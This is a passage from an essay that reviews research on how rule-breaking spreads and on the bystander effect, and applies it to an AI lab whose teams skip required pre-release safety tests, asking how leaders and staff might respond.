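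Disapproval also had an effect beyond the place where people saw it. In a second experiment, with 137 visitors, some saw the confederate pick up a bag in the parking lot, and others saw this on a path separated from the lot by a brick wall. Overall, littering fell from 22% to 6.7%, and the location made no detectable difference. A third experiment found that reminders of what people approve of influenced behaviour across settings more reliably than reminders of what people do.

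Picking up a bag expresses disapproval, but it also sets an example and shows that someone is willing to make an effort. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013), in *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, studied whether seeing such effort makes people more helpful in general. In Groningen, a confederate holding a bicycle dropped some oranges in front of people walking alone. On a tidy street, 40% of 50 people helped, compared with 64% of 56 who had just seen someone drop a drinks can and pick it up, and 82% of 61 who had just passed someone sweeping up other people's rubbish.

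The pattern was similar when people passed a fallen bicycle. Among those walking alone, 6% picked it up when rubbish bags stood in the alley, 20% when the alley was tidy, and 34% when it was tidy and they had seen someone pick up a can. In another experiment, rubbish bags cut the share of passers-by who posted a lost letter from 24% to 10%, a much larger drop than in Munich or Seattle.

Keizer and colleagues explain this with goal-framing theory. A tidy street is only weak evidence that people there care about rules, because passersby can't see the work that went into it. Seeing someone sweep the street is much stronger evidence. The researchers therefore advise cities to clean up while people are watching.

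The differences in the orange experiment are too large to put down to chance, but the pedestrians had just watched a stranger do a useful chore, and they may have copied the helpfulness without drawing any conclusion about rules. An engineer who sees a colleague finish another team's tests might also become more helpful. However, the pedestrians met the dropped oranges only about 20 metres after passing the sweeper, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next launch.

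### Signs beside graffiti

Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2011), in *The reversal effect of prohibition signs*, tested signs in an alley where cyclists found flyers on their handlebars. When the alley was littered, 39% of cyclists took the flyer with them, but only 30% did when a sign forbade littering. Signs against graffiti had a similar effect on whether cyclists followed the rule against littering. In an alley with graffiti on the walls, 37% took the flyer with them when there was no sign, compared with 28% when a sign forbade graffiti.

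In a clean alley, the signs appeared to help. The share of cyclists who took the flyer rose from 53% to 61% with the litter sign, which was not significant, and to 68% with the graffiti sign. Keizer and colleagues argue that a sign makes people think about the rule and look for evidence of whether others respect it, so the sign backfires when the evidence shows that they don't.

The claim that signs do harm is statistically weak. The researchers reported one-sided p-values of 0.045 and 0.046 for the two harmful effects, and the usual two-sided values would be about 0.09. The researchers had also checked the results at about 75 cyclists per condition, found no significant difference, and then roughly doubled the sample, the kind of sequential testing that Wicherts and Bakker criticized. Cyclists were not randomly assigned to conditions, so differences between days could have affected the results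 as much as the sign did.

The evidence is somewhat better for the broader idea that signs make people more sensitive to their surroundings. Graffiti reduced the share of people who took their flyer with them by 16 percentage points without a sign and by 40 points with one, a difference that would rarely arise by chance alone (p ≈ 0.01). But some of these observations may come from the 2008 graffiti experiment, because the figures for the first 77 cyclists in each version with a graffiti sign match the figures from that experiment. In Dear-Ferguson's online study, a sign against littering changed neither how much people thought about the rule nor what they believed others did or approved of.

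A lab's nearest equivalent to the sign is a message reminding staff that every release needs all twenty tests. The message probably does no harm if the results page is full, but if half the page is blank, it could draw attention to how many teams have ignored the rule. Keizer and colleagues advise against putting up signs where nobody enforces the rule, which seems sensible even if the measured harm turns out to be a fluke. In an interview with the University of Groningen (2010), Keizer said that Dutch television advertisements for public campaigns often showed people behaving badly, and that they should show people behaving well.

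A new "no parking" sign turns ordinary parking into a violation. Something similar can happen when a lab publishes a safety framework. If the framework calls for twenty tests and a team keeps running the ten it has always run, its colleagues will see it break the rule every time.

### A cheat in the wrong T-shirt

The people who dropped bags and handbills were strangers, and the visitors had no reason to identify with them. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, reported that who breaks the rule matters a great deal. In their first experiment, 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University had five minutes to solve up to 20 arithmetic puzzles and could keep 50 cents for each one they solved. In most versions, the students then shredded their answers and paid themselves, so they could cheat without getting caught.

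In two of these versions, an actor stood up after a minute, made the obviously impossible claim that he had solved all 20 puzzles, and left with the full $10. When he wore a plain T-shirt and passed for a fellow student, 9 of 37 students (24.3%) also claimed to have solved all 20. When he wore a T-shirt from the rival University of Pittsburgh, 1 of 28 (3.6%) did. On average, students reported more solved puzzles after seeing the apparent classmate cheat than when nobody cheated openly, and fewer after seeing the outsider cheat.

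If this result is sound, it is evidence against the idea that people copy violations only because they think they will get away with it, since both actors got away with it equally well. The researchers suggest that students treated a classmate's conduct as a guide to what people like them did, but wanted to distance themselves from a cheater from the rival university. In a second experiment, the actor asked aloud whether cheating was allowed instead of cheating, and the experimenter answered that students could do whatever they wanted. Students cheated less after this exchange, perhaps because it made them think about honesty.

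The data are open to serious doubt. Harvard University investigated Gino over suspected data falsification in other papers and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies wrongdoing. Gino's collaborators describe where their data came from in a project called Many Co-Authors. In the project's *Living #135* (2023), Ayal says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, while Ariely says he does not know. Both say that they never had the raw data and that no data are available for reproducing the results. Outsiders therefore cannot check the experiments, though this does not show that anyone falsified them. The paper also reverses the parking garage result, reporting that the confederate increased littering in the clean garage and reduced it in the dirty one.

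Ayal lists later work that points in the same direction. In a 2019 study by Aksoy and Palma, people cheated more when members of their own group could see them than when outsiders could. In a 2022 study by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall, immoral behaviour by a member of people's own group encouraged them to behave immorally too, unless it was too extreme, while an outsider's immoral behaviour made them behave better. Neither study repeats the 2009 experiment, and the second is more relevant because the first changed who was watching rather than who had cheated. The two studies make the general idea plausible, but the figures of 24.3% and 3.6% deserve very little weight.

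In an AI lab, the neighbouring team is plainly part of the in-group. If the idea is right, that team's shortcut would be more likely to spread than one at a rival company. Staff might even take the rival's shortcut as a reason to be stricter. Researchers at other labs have publicly criticized Elon Musk's company xAI over its safety practices, which could be a way of distancing themselves from it. But engineers often change employers, and they may see a rival's researchers as members of the same profession. They may also have competitive reasons to follow a rival they disapprove of.

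### What people do not know

If people copy what others like them do, a rule may be safer when they don't know about violations. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz made this argument in a 1968 essay. As Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut summarize it in *The Preventive Effect of Ignorance*, people underestimate how often others break rules, and this keeps the rules stable. If everyone learned about all the tax evasion, fare dodging and adultery around them, the norms would lose legitimacy and might collapse. Punishment would also get harder, because punishing a large share of the population takes far more resources than punishing a few offenders.

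The same three sociologists tested part of this argument in *Lifting the veil of ignorance* (2011). They asked 466 people to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but a fair die shows each number about a sixth of the time, so too many high numbers would show how much the group lied. Some participants then learned about others' lying, while a control group did not, and everybody rolled again. Lying spread more among those who had learned about it.

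This is better evidence about why violations spread than the Groningen experiments, because the researchers had removed any chance of punishment. Participants who heard about the liars could not conclude that lying had become safer, so lower expectations of punishment cannot be the whole explanation.

The experiment supports Popitz's claim that bad news about others can weaken a norm, but it does not show that secrecy is better overall. A liar in the experiment only cost the researchers some money, whereas a skipped test could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Inspectors who believe violations are rare also have less reason to look for them, so more violations may go undetected. A leak could also reveal two years of half-finished testing at once, and staff would then learn both that the practice was common and that their leaders had hidden it.

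Popitz also assumes that people underestimate how common violations are. Sometimes they overestimate it, and learning the true rate can then improve their behaviour. University campaigns against heavy drinking, for example, tell students that their peers drink less than they think. But learning the average can also lead people who were doing better than average to do worse. FORRT describes a 2007 study by Schultz and colleagues in which some households that used little electricity began to use more after learning how they compared with their neighbours. The researchers prevented this by adding a smiling face to show approval of low use. If a lab told its teams that the average release completes 17 of 20 tests, a team that runs 12 might run more, but a team that runs all 20 might run fewer unless the lab also made clear that it wanted all 20.

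### Telling the rest of the lab

Suppose the lab's leaders discover the ten blank rows and have to decide what to tell staff. If the other releases all have full rows, they can say so. Staff would then learn about the lapse along with evidence that nearly every team does the work, so the risk of imitation should be fairly low. If half the releases have blank rows, announcing only the total would probably make things worse, because each team would learn that skipping tests is normal.

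However many violations there are, leaders can make their disapproval visible. They could say that the release should not have gone ahead, and have someone run the ten missing tests where other teams can see the results arrive. A general reminder of the rule would be a poor alternative, because it resembles the sign in the littered alley. If leaders know that violations are common, they could start filling in the old rows before they publish the count, so that staff hear about the problem and the repair together. Visible correction has the most consistent support of the conditions that might make publicity helpful, but the evidence comes from studies involving flyers, bicycles and oranges, and no one has tested it on engineers with a deadline.

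Staff also have to recognize that a violation is being corrected. Anthropic may have been right to lengthen its testing interval after missing a deadline, but finishing overdue work looks much more like picking up litter than changing a deadline does.

Auditors, boards and regulators still need the full count of violations. Popitz's argument is about people who might copy a violation, so it is no reason to hide violations from the people whose job is to stop them.

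## Does rule-breaking spread between colleagues at work?

Most passers-by in the street experiments had never met the person who broke the rule, whereas colleagues may have worked together for years. Colleagues also have salaries and reputations to lose, and they can teach each other how to break a rule without getting caught. Researchers can't plant dishonest employees in a company as easily as they can scatter rubbish in an alley, so the influence of colleagues on each other is hard to study.

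### Why offenders cluster

The American investment firm Stratton Oakmont was known for fraud before it was expelled from the industry. Many of its advisers then moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) open their working paper *Is Fraud Contagious?* with this case. The fraud may have spread from the advisers, but the firms willing to hire them may already have had lax supervision or staff open to fraud.

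Similar people often choose the same employer. An AI lab known for quick releases would probably attract engineers who dislike lengthy testing, and they might all cut corners even if none of them looked at another team's results. A shared manager or pay scheme could also lead colleagues to cut corners without influencing each other. The economist Charles Manski described a further difficulty, the reflection problem. If two colleagues start cheating in the same year, either may have influenced the other, and their records wouldn't show who influenced whom.

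### New colleagues through a merger

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) avoid most of these problems by studying mergers between American financial advisory firms. Advisers whose firm merges with another get new colleagues they did not choose. The firms choose each other, but the effect on a particular branch depends on who works for the other firm in the same city.

Suppose a firm with branches in Atlanta and Boston, both with clean records, buys a second firm with branches in the same cities. The second firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, but its Boston advisers don't. After the merger, the two firms' advisers in each city share an office. If the merger disrupted supervision throughout the firm, misconduct among the first firm's advisers should rise in both cities. If it rises more in Atlanta, the new colleagues are the more likely cause. To avoid the reflection problem,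 Dimmock and colleagues measured the newcomers' misconduct before the merger and the existing advisers' misconduct after it.

The working paper covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct after the merger if their new colleagues had a history of it. Misconduct meant client complaints that had not been dismissed or withdrawn, such as complaints about trading without permission or trading excessively to earn commissions.

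The 37% increase is substantial, but it adds few offenders because misconduct is rare. In the working paper, about 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, so the increase amounts to roughly six more offenders per thousand advisers. Nearly all advisers who gained dishonest colleagues committed no misconduct in those three years.

Dimmock and colleagues also tested whether chance, lax local supervisors or poor controls at the other firm's branch could explain the effect. When they reassigned advisers to branches at random, 5,000 times, they never got an effect even half as large as the real one. The result barely changed when they excluded all supervisors. If poor controls were the cause, the acquired firm's advisers should have been affected most, since they usually moved into the acquirer's offices and presumably came under its controls. But the effect was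 about as strong for the acquirer's own advisers.

The effect was somewhat stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity. This fits the idea that people copy members of their own group, although the working paper's evidence for these differences was fairly weak.

Tookes and Yimfor, in *Misconduct Synergies*, found that new disclosures of misconduct in the industry fell by 17 to 22% after mergers, partly because many offenders at the acquired firms left. This is compatible with the contagion result, which compares branches within the same merger, because a merger can reduce misconduct overall and still increase it in the offices that receive offenders. The overall decline suggests that managers can outweigh the influence of bad colleagues by removing them, although many of those who left found work elsewhere in the industry.

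### How many extra cases?

Dimmock and Gerken put the "social multiplier" of misconduct at 1.59, meaning that each case leads, on average, to another 0.59 cases among colleagues. They give this figure in an article for managers, reprinted in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork*.

The multiplier of 1.59 probably assumes that each case directly causes 0.37 further cases, each of those causes another 0.37, and so on. The total is then 1 + 0.37 + 0.37² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.59. But 37% is the increase in one adviser's small chance of committing misconduct, not the number of cases an offender causes. If an offender joins 20 colleagues who each have a 1.65% chance of committing misconduct over three years, a 37% increase adds only about 0.12 cases, though it would add more in a larger office. The multiplier illustrates how cases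 can build on each other, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting how many skipped tests will follow from the first one.

### What colleagues learn from an offender

In an interview for Marketplace's *one bad employee might spoil whole bunch* (2018), Gerken explained that employees who have behaved well revise their beliefs about the consequences of breaking the rules when they see a colleague do it and perhaps get a bonus. They may also pick up techniques, or come to share an office culture that has little respect for clients. The merger data cannot show which of these matters most.

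*The Unequal Diffusion of Honesty and Dishonesty in Workplace Networks* (Ferrali, 2025) offers some evidence for the practical explanation. Ferrali used a natural experiment inside a large company and found that dishonest behaviour spread between employees but honest behaviour did not, probably because employees passed on information about opportunities to collude. The equivalent in an AI lab would be an engineer showing a colleague how to give a model one attempt at each task and still fill every row of the results page. Learning how to skip tests unnoticed would be more useful to the colleague than knowing that another team had skipped theirs.

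Colleagues may also respond to each other strategically. *The Influence of Peers in Worker Misconduct*, a study of theft in restaurants, argues that employees under monitoring adjust their misconduct to what their colleagues are doing from day to day. If a lab's managers had just discovered ten blank rows, the neighbouring team might run all its tests this month because it expected a check. That would look like a stronger norm, but the team could start skipping tests again once the managers turned to something else.

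The merger study is good evidence that colleagues can influence serious misconduct, even among professionals who could lose their licences. This matters because seeing disorder in public places had at most a weak effect on theft. However, a dishonest adviser earns commissions by deceiving a client, whereas an engineer who shortens a test mainly saves time and may not think of it as cheating. That could make the shortcut easier to copy. It would also be harder to detect, since there is no client to complain about a skipped test.

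### Moving to a more lenient workplace

People also change their behaviour when they change employers. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, studied inspectors in a northern US state who tested whether cars met pollution limits. A skilled inspector could pass almost any car by making temporary adjustments or secretly testing a different car. Private stations had a reason to allow this, because customers tend to return to stations that pass their cars.

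Pierce and Snyder followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one station in 2003 and 2004. They first estimated how lenient each station was from the results of its other inspectors, allowing for the model, age and mileage of the cars. They then checked whether the same inspector passed more cars at a more lenient station. When an inspector moved to a station with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher for comparable cars, the inspector's own pass rate rose by just under 2 points. An alternative statistical method gave a rise of about 1 to 1.4 points.

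Inspectors who moved to a new station seem to have adapted almost at once, since the effect was no weaker in the first month than later. That makes a gradual change of conscience unlikely. They may have just done what the new station told or paid them to do. On nearly half of the days in the data, only one inspector was working at the station, so there was often no colleague to imitate. Pierce and Snyder say that they cannot separate the influence of colleagues from that of company policy and pay, and cannot be certain about cause and effect, because inspectors chose when and where to move.

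The effect was more than three times as strong at large stations as at small ones. It was also much weaker among the inspectors who did the most tests, perhaps because they had firmer habits.

If engineers behave similarly, one who moves from a careful AI lab to a hasty one would start testing less thoroughly within weeks, but would keep most of their old standards. An engineer who moves the other way might improve by the same amount. Pierce and Snyder did not estimate the two directions separately, though, so people may loosen their standards more readily than they tighten them. Unlike the work at an inspection station, an AI release involves many people, and a newcomer with high standards could try to persuade them.

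### Who leaves

Skilled employees who dislike misconduct at their firm can look for another job, and Gelman and Shoham (2026), in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers’ Decisions*, show that this happens among American financial advisers. They used records from 2004 to 2019 and classed advisers as honest if they had no history of misconduct. About 17% of all advisers leave their firm in a typical year. After a marked rise in misconduct at a firm (one standard deviation), the chance that an honest adviser would leave rose by about 2.5 percentage points more than the chance that a dishonest one would. Honest advisers who left tended to join firms with less misconduct.

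Gelman and Shoham think these advisers were mainly protecting their reputations. Advisers were more likely to leave if the misconduct happened nearby, involved senior staff or reached the news, or if they had sophisticated clients who would care about it. An adviser who changes firms can also take many clients with them.

Departures of this kind can make misconduct more common at a firm even if employees don't copy each other. Where more honest advisers left after misconduct, firms that tolerated misconduct hired more people with a record of it. Similarly, an AI lab that lost its most careful engineers after a rushed release could cut more corners even if the remaining employees behaved exactly as before.

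AI researchers with many job offers could leave as easily as financial advisers, but they may have less reason to. Staying would do less damage to their reputations, because outsiders rarely know which team skipped a test, whereas clients can look up an adviser's firm and its record. Researchers who care about safety might also stay because they expect a less careful person to replace them. No comparable records exist for AI researchers, so it is unclear whether they usually leave or stay.

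### Bosses and co-workers

Most corner-cutting in a lab would resemble a breach of workplace safety rules more than fraud. Fugas and colleagues looked at what supervisors and co-workers each do and approve of. They distinguish compliance, which means following the safety rules, from proactive behaviour, which goes beyond them. An engineer might run all twenty required tests because the boss insists, but ask another team about its blank rows only if colleagues usually ask such questions.

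The influence of supervisors is hard to separate from that of co-workers. Fugas and colleagues collected data over time, which helps show whether beliefs about colleagues came before a change in behaviour. But people with the same supervisor usually have the same workload too. A merger that brings in new colleagues is a better test, and in mergers the offenders' influence did not depend on supervisors. In the working paper by Dimmock and colleagues, a supervisor with a record of misconduct had no clear effect beyond that of the other newcomers.

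In hospitals, rule-breaking seems to spread from both peers and senior staff. *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene* (2003) reports observations of staff before and after a hospital moved to a new building. Hand-washing became much less common after the move, even though more sinks made it easier. Staff were also much less likely to wash their hands if someone of equal or higher rank in the room did not. When that person did wash, staff were no more likely to wash than people who had entered the room alone.

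Shared circumstances may explain some of this pattern. If a patient suddenly needs help, a doctor and a nurse may both skip washing their hands without either copying the other. Nobody randomly assigned staff to rooms, so this result is weaker evidence of copying than the merger study.

In *Adherence to basic hygiene routines in an infectious disease setting* (2026), a survey of 69 hospital staff, 59% completely disagreed that they matched their hand hygiene to their colleagues', while 52% largely or completely agreed that acute situations affected it. Those who disagreed may be right, or they may not notice an influence that an observer could see. A lab would therefore learn little about whether shortcuts spread by asking its engineers whether they copy each other.

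The hospital evidence is relevant to AI researchers because doctors and nurses also have a professional commitment to safety, and a skipped hand-wash rarely has a visible consequence. Some of them skipped hand-washing even though they cared about patients, so researchers who care about AI risk may still leave testing incomplete.

Hand-washers had no influence, which matches Ferrali's result that honest behaviour did not spread. But in Groningen, people became more helpful after watching someone clear up rubbish. This may be because a doctor who washes their hands is only doing what everyone should, whereas someone who sweeps up other people's litter makes an unusual effort to restore order. If so, a team that quietly runs its own twenty tests will have little effect on its neighbours, and a team that fills in somebody else's ten blank rows may have more.

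### Adding to messy code

The evidence closest to an AI lab's daily work comes from an experiment on programmers. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean code that saves time now but makes later changes slower or riskier. In *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) asked 29 developers to extend two small programs by adding a new type of room to one that handled room bookings and a new type of ticket to one that sold travel tickets.

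Each program had a clean version and a messy one. In the messy version, the researchers gave variables (named items that store data) uninformative names, such as "a" and "b" instead of "distance" and "time", and repeated code that should have been written once and reused. Each developer received one program clean and the other messy, in random order, so the researchers could compare the same person's work on clean and messy code. Some developers finished only one task, which left 51 submissions.

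Developers working on the messy version were about twice as likely to duplicate existing code and more than five times as likely to name a new variable poorly. An automated checker also found about 117% more other faults in their work. The experiment was small, so the precise figures are uncertain, and the results for other faults are compatible with anything from less than 10% more to more than four times as many.

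The faults that the automated checker found differed from those the researchers had planted, so imitation alone cannot explain them. Levén and colleagues conclude that something like the broken windows effect is involved, in which developers see signs of neglect and infer that nobody cares about quality. Some participants were discouraged, and one said they "hardly had the will to finish the task" and just made sure that the program passed its tests.

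A simpler possible explanation is that code full of meaningless names is harder to understand, and people make more mistakes when they are confused. Participants didn't spend noticeably longer on the messy versions, so they may have run out of patience without concluding anything about what other programmers considered acceptable. Some also had a sensible reason to use poor names, since a program with two naming styles can be more confusing than one with a single bad style. To separate these explanations, a study would need code that is equally hard to read but comes with clear evidence that its owners care about it.

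The experiment resembles an AI lab in the type of work and the skills required. Participants' professional experience made little clear difference to the quality of their code, though the sample was too small to show whether experts resist the influence of messy code better than beginners. But the participants were volunteers working alone on programs they would never see again. In a company, they would have had to maintain the code, and a colleague might have reviewed it.

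Safety tests are software too, so shortcuts in them could spread the same way poor variable names do. Suppose the team with ten blank rows had also written its test program to give the model only one attempt at each task. A team preparing the next model's tests might build on that program and keep the setting because it looks like the lab's standard or because nobody has time to question it. The shortcut could then survive long after the people who first took it had left, without anyone deciding to break a rule. Researchers committed to safety would be vulnerable too, because the shortcut can spread this way regardless of anyone's attitude to safety.

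Some of the developers improved the poor code they had inherited. The instructions allowed them to change any part of the program, and one rewrote the bad code in what he called a "refactoring spree". Another looked for further problems because the obvious ones had made them suspicious. Others thought the program was in too bad a state to be worth the effort. Levén and colleagues interviewed only six participants, who seemed keener than the rest, so repairs may be rarer than the interviews suggest. Some of the older developers objected to mixing repairs with new work and wanted the team to set aside separate time for repairs. A lab with one launch after another might never find that time.

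## Does shared responsibility stop people from speaking up?

Dozens of people at a lab may open the results page with the ten blank rows, and any of them could report the gap, but each might assume somebody else already has. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act too. People who stay silent for this reason may strongly disapprove of the shortcut and not intend to take one themselves. Their silence can still help it spread, because other teams may mistake it for approval.

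### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, began with the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times had reported that at least 38 people watched the attack from their apartments and none called the police. Later researchers have questioned that account. At the time, commentators blamed moral decay and the coldness of city life, but Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the cause. Each witness could see figures in other windows, so they knew others were watching but not what those people were doing.

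To test this, they put students in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. One participant mentioned he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. His voice and those of any other participants were recordings. The intercom let only one person speak at a time, so students could not find out how anyone else was reacting.

Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's microphone cut out. So did 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those who thought four others were listening never did.

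The students who stayed in their rooms seemed concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still hesitating when the experiment ended. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected them.

Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why being in a group might keep people from helping. Group members share the responsibility, they share any blame, and each can imagine that someone else is already helping. All three could apply to the blank rows. For example, nobody would single out one onlooker among fifty if the model later caused harm.

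### Will anyone help?

What matters most to the victim is whether at least one bystander acts. Darley and Latané calculated from their results that if each of five listeners has a 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. This is almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. But people responded more slowly when they believed that four others were listening. After 45 seconds, none of them had gone for help, compared with about half of the lone listeners.

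Later research has confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but has also found limits. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled decades of studies and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone, but only 6% did if someone else was with them. When he was large and powerful, the figures were 44% and 40%. When the danger is obvious, people may be less likely to doubt that they need to act.

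Evidence from real street conflicts is even more hopeful. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of intervention by about 10%. On average, about four of the 16 bystanders present intervened, so the victim usually got help even though most people did nothing. According to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*, the researchers counted even a calming touch as an intervention, and many of the bystanders may have been drinking.

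A skipped safety test looks much less like an emergency than a street fight does, and more like littering, which passers-by in Seattle hardly ever challenged. Delay also matters more than it seems to, because a report that arrives after the launch can't prevent it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, who later worked on the die-rolling experiment, described this kind of situation as a mathematical game called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people know about the blank rows. If at least one of them reports the problem, the lab runs the missing tests and each of the n people gains a benefit b. Anyone who reports it loses a smaller amount c, for example by having an awkward week with the release team. If nobody reports it, everyone gets nothing.

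If only one person knew about the problem, they would report it, because b − c is better than nothing. In a group, each person would prefer that someone else report it. Reporting gives b − c for certain, while staying silent gives the full b unless the other n − 1 people all stay silent. If each person stays silent with probability q, silence is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

In the game's mixed equilibrium, everyone chooses at random with the same probabilities, and nobody could do better by changing their own. That is only possible if reporting and staying silent are worth the same:

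b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody reports is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, c/b is 0.2. With two people, each stays silent with probability 0.2, so nobody reports 4% of the time. With ten people, each stays silent with probability 0.2^(1/9), or about 0.84, so nobody reports about 17% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens if the cost falls by three quarters.

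| People who know | Each stays silent (c/b = 0.2) | Nobody reports (c/b = 0.2) | Nobody reports (c/b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 99% | 20% | 4.9% |

In this model, a larger group has more potential reporters, but each is so much less likely to speak up that the overall chance of a report falls. Most of that drop occurs while the group is still small. The chance that nobody reports never rises above c/b, so sharing a risk report with 200 employees, as Anthropic has promised to do, is only slightly worse in the model than sharing it with ten.

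These figures hold only if everyone knows about the problem, knows how many others know, has the same amount to gain and lose, and decides without talking to anyone. Real colleagues can ask each other whether anyone has reported the problem. The model also assumes that one report is enough. If managers tend to ignore the first complaint and act on the fifth, a large group of informed staff becomes much more useful.

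The benefit, b, is the hardest part to apply to AI. A dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the lab, so b depends on how much the lab's staff care about those people. For employees who think only of their careers, b may be less than c, and then nobody reports, however few people know. For those who care a great deal, c/b may be close to zero, which would make total silence very unlikely.

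Naming one responsible person changes the outcome of the game without any reward or threat. The game has other equilibria in which one particular person always reports and the rest rely on them, but identical people can't tell who that should be. If the lab names someone, that person knows the others will stay silent, and so reports. With ten people, the chance that nobody reports falls from 17% to zero.

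In a real lab, naming one person would not guarantee a report. That person might be on holiday, or might work for the manager who ordered the shortcut and so face a cost greater than b. Everyone else would have learned that reporting was not their job. It would be safer to name a deputy as well and keep a reporting channel open to all staff.

Lowering the cost of speaking up helps even if nobody is in charge. When c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance that ten people all stay silent drops from 17% to 3.6%, although each person still stays silent 72% of the time. Anonymous reporting and whistleblower laws that limit retaliation could both lower the cost.

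### Open secrets at work

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern among employees. The first of its three studies, described in Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company. Employees were less willing to raise a problem with management when they thought their colleagues also knew about it.

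The survey alone could not show that shared knowledge caused the silence. For example, people may stay quiet about widely known problems because managers have already refused to fix them. But the researchers found the same pattern in experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The pattern also held when they accounted for whether participants felt safe speaking up and thought it would do any good. So a lab could convince its staff that reporting problems is safe and still hear nothing about the blank rows.

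Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where coworkers got on well with their managers. A junior engineer might leave the blank rows to a senior researcher who has lunch with the head of safety every week, while the senior researcher assumes that the people closer to the testing have dealt with them.

The evidence is limited because the working adults were responding to an imagined scenario, where speaking up carried no risk. The main finding is also about each person's willingness to speak, which can fall sharply while the chance that somebody speaks changes little, as the seizure experiment showed.

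Once one person speaks up, others may follow. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* found, in a study of people's daily experiences at work and in an experiment, that seeing a coworker speak up inspired observers to do the same. A second report is wasted effort in the volunteer's dilemma, but in a lab it may persuade managers to act. The first person to object to the blank rows might therefore achieve more in a meeting than in a private message, if they can risk the attention.

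### When people share the decision

People may stay silent about somebody else's shortcut, but they may also do things in a shared decision that they would refuse to do alone. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested this with a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy, but laboratories had no use for them and would otherwise have killed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards.

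Some participants decided alone whether to receive €10 and have one mouse killed. Others were in groups of eight who decided at the same time about eight mice. Each member who chose the killing received €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 46.0% of people chose the money when deciding alone and 58.6% in groups, a difference that was only just statistically significant. In a second experiment, people could keep €10 or have a larger sum go to a children's cancer charity. The share who kept the money was 39.7% alone and 58.3% in groups, which is considerably stronger evidence that people choose the money more often in groups.

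The researchers explain the difference by how likely people thought it was that their own choice would change the outcome. Of the seventeen group members who guessed that nobody else would choose to kill the mice, only one chose to do so. Uninvolved observers of the charity experiment made similar predictions to the participants, which is some evidence that people didn't adjust their guesses to excuse their choices.

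When people in groups made the charity decision a second time, after learning that someone in their group had destroyed the donation, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. The share hardly changed among people who decided alone. Similarly, a lab's review team that had once objected without effect might find it easier to approve the next rushed release.

The mice died in every group, but this was almost inevitable because one member willing to kill was enough. Even if group members had been no more willing to kill than people who decided alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54^8, or less than 1%. Falk and Szech advise organizations to make individuals responsible instead of giving groups a decision that their least scrupulous member can settle.

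Whether this applies to a lab depends on how the lab makes decisions. If any of several managers can approve a half-tested model, each may expect another to sign if they refuse. That excuse doesn't apply if a single refusal can block the release. Falk and colleagues quote a similar excuse from Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses, who said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO". Yet about 18% of the participants who saw no chance that their choice would matter still chose to spare the mice.

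Colleagues can also break rules out of loyalty to each other. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people roll dice in private for 20 rounds. The first player reported a number, and the second saw it before rolling. If their reported numbers matched, each received that many euros, and otherwise neither received anything. Honest pairs would have matched about 17% of the time. The pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people who played both roles alone.

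The first player's reports seemed to influence the second's. The second player claimed a match every time in all five pairs where the first player always reported a six, but in only five of the other fifteen pairs. However, the partners saw each other's reports throughout, so a first player may have kept reporting sixes because the second kept claiming matches. The same pattern appeared in a British replication, which had the same weakness.

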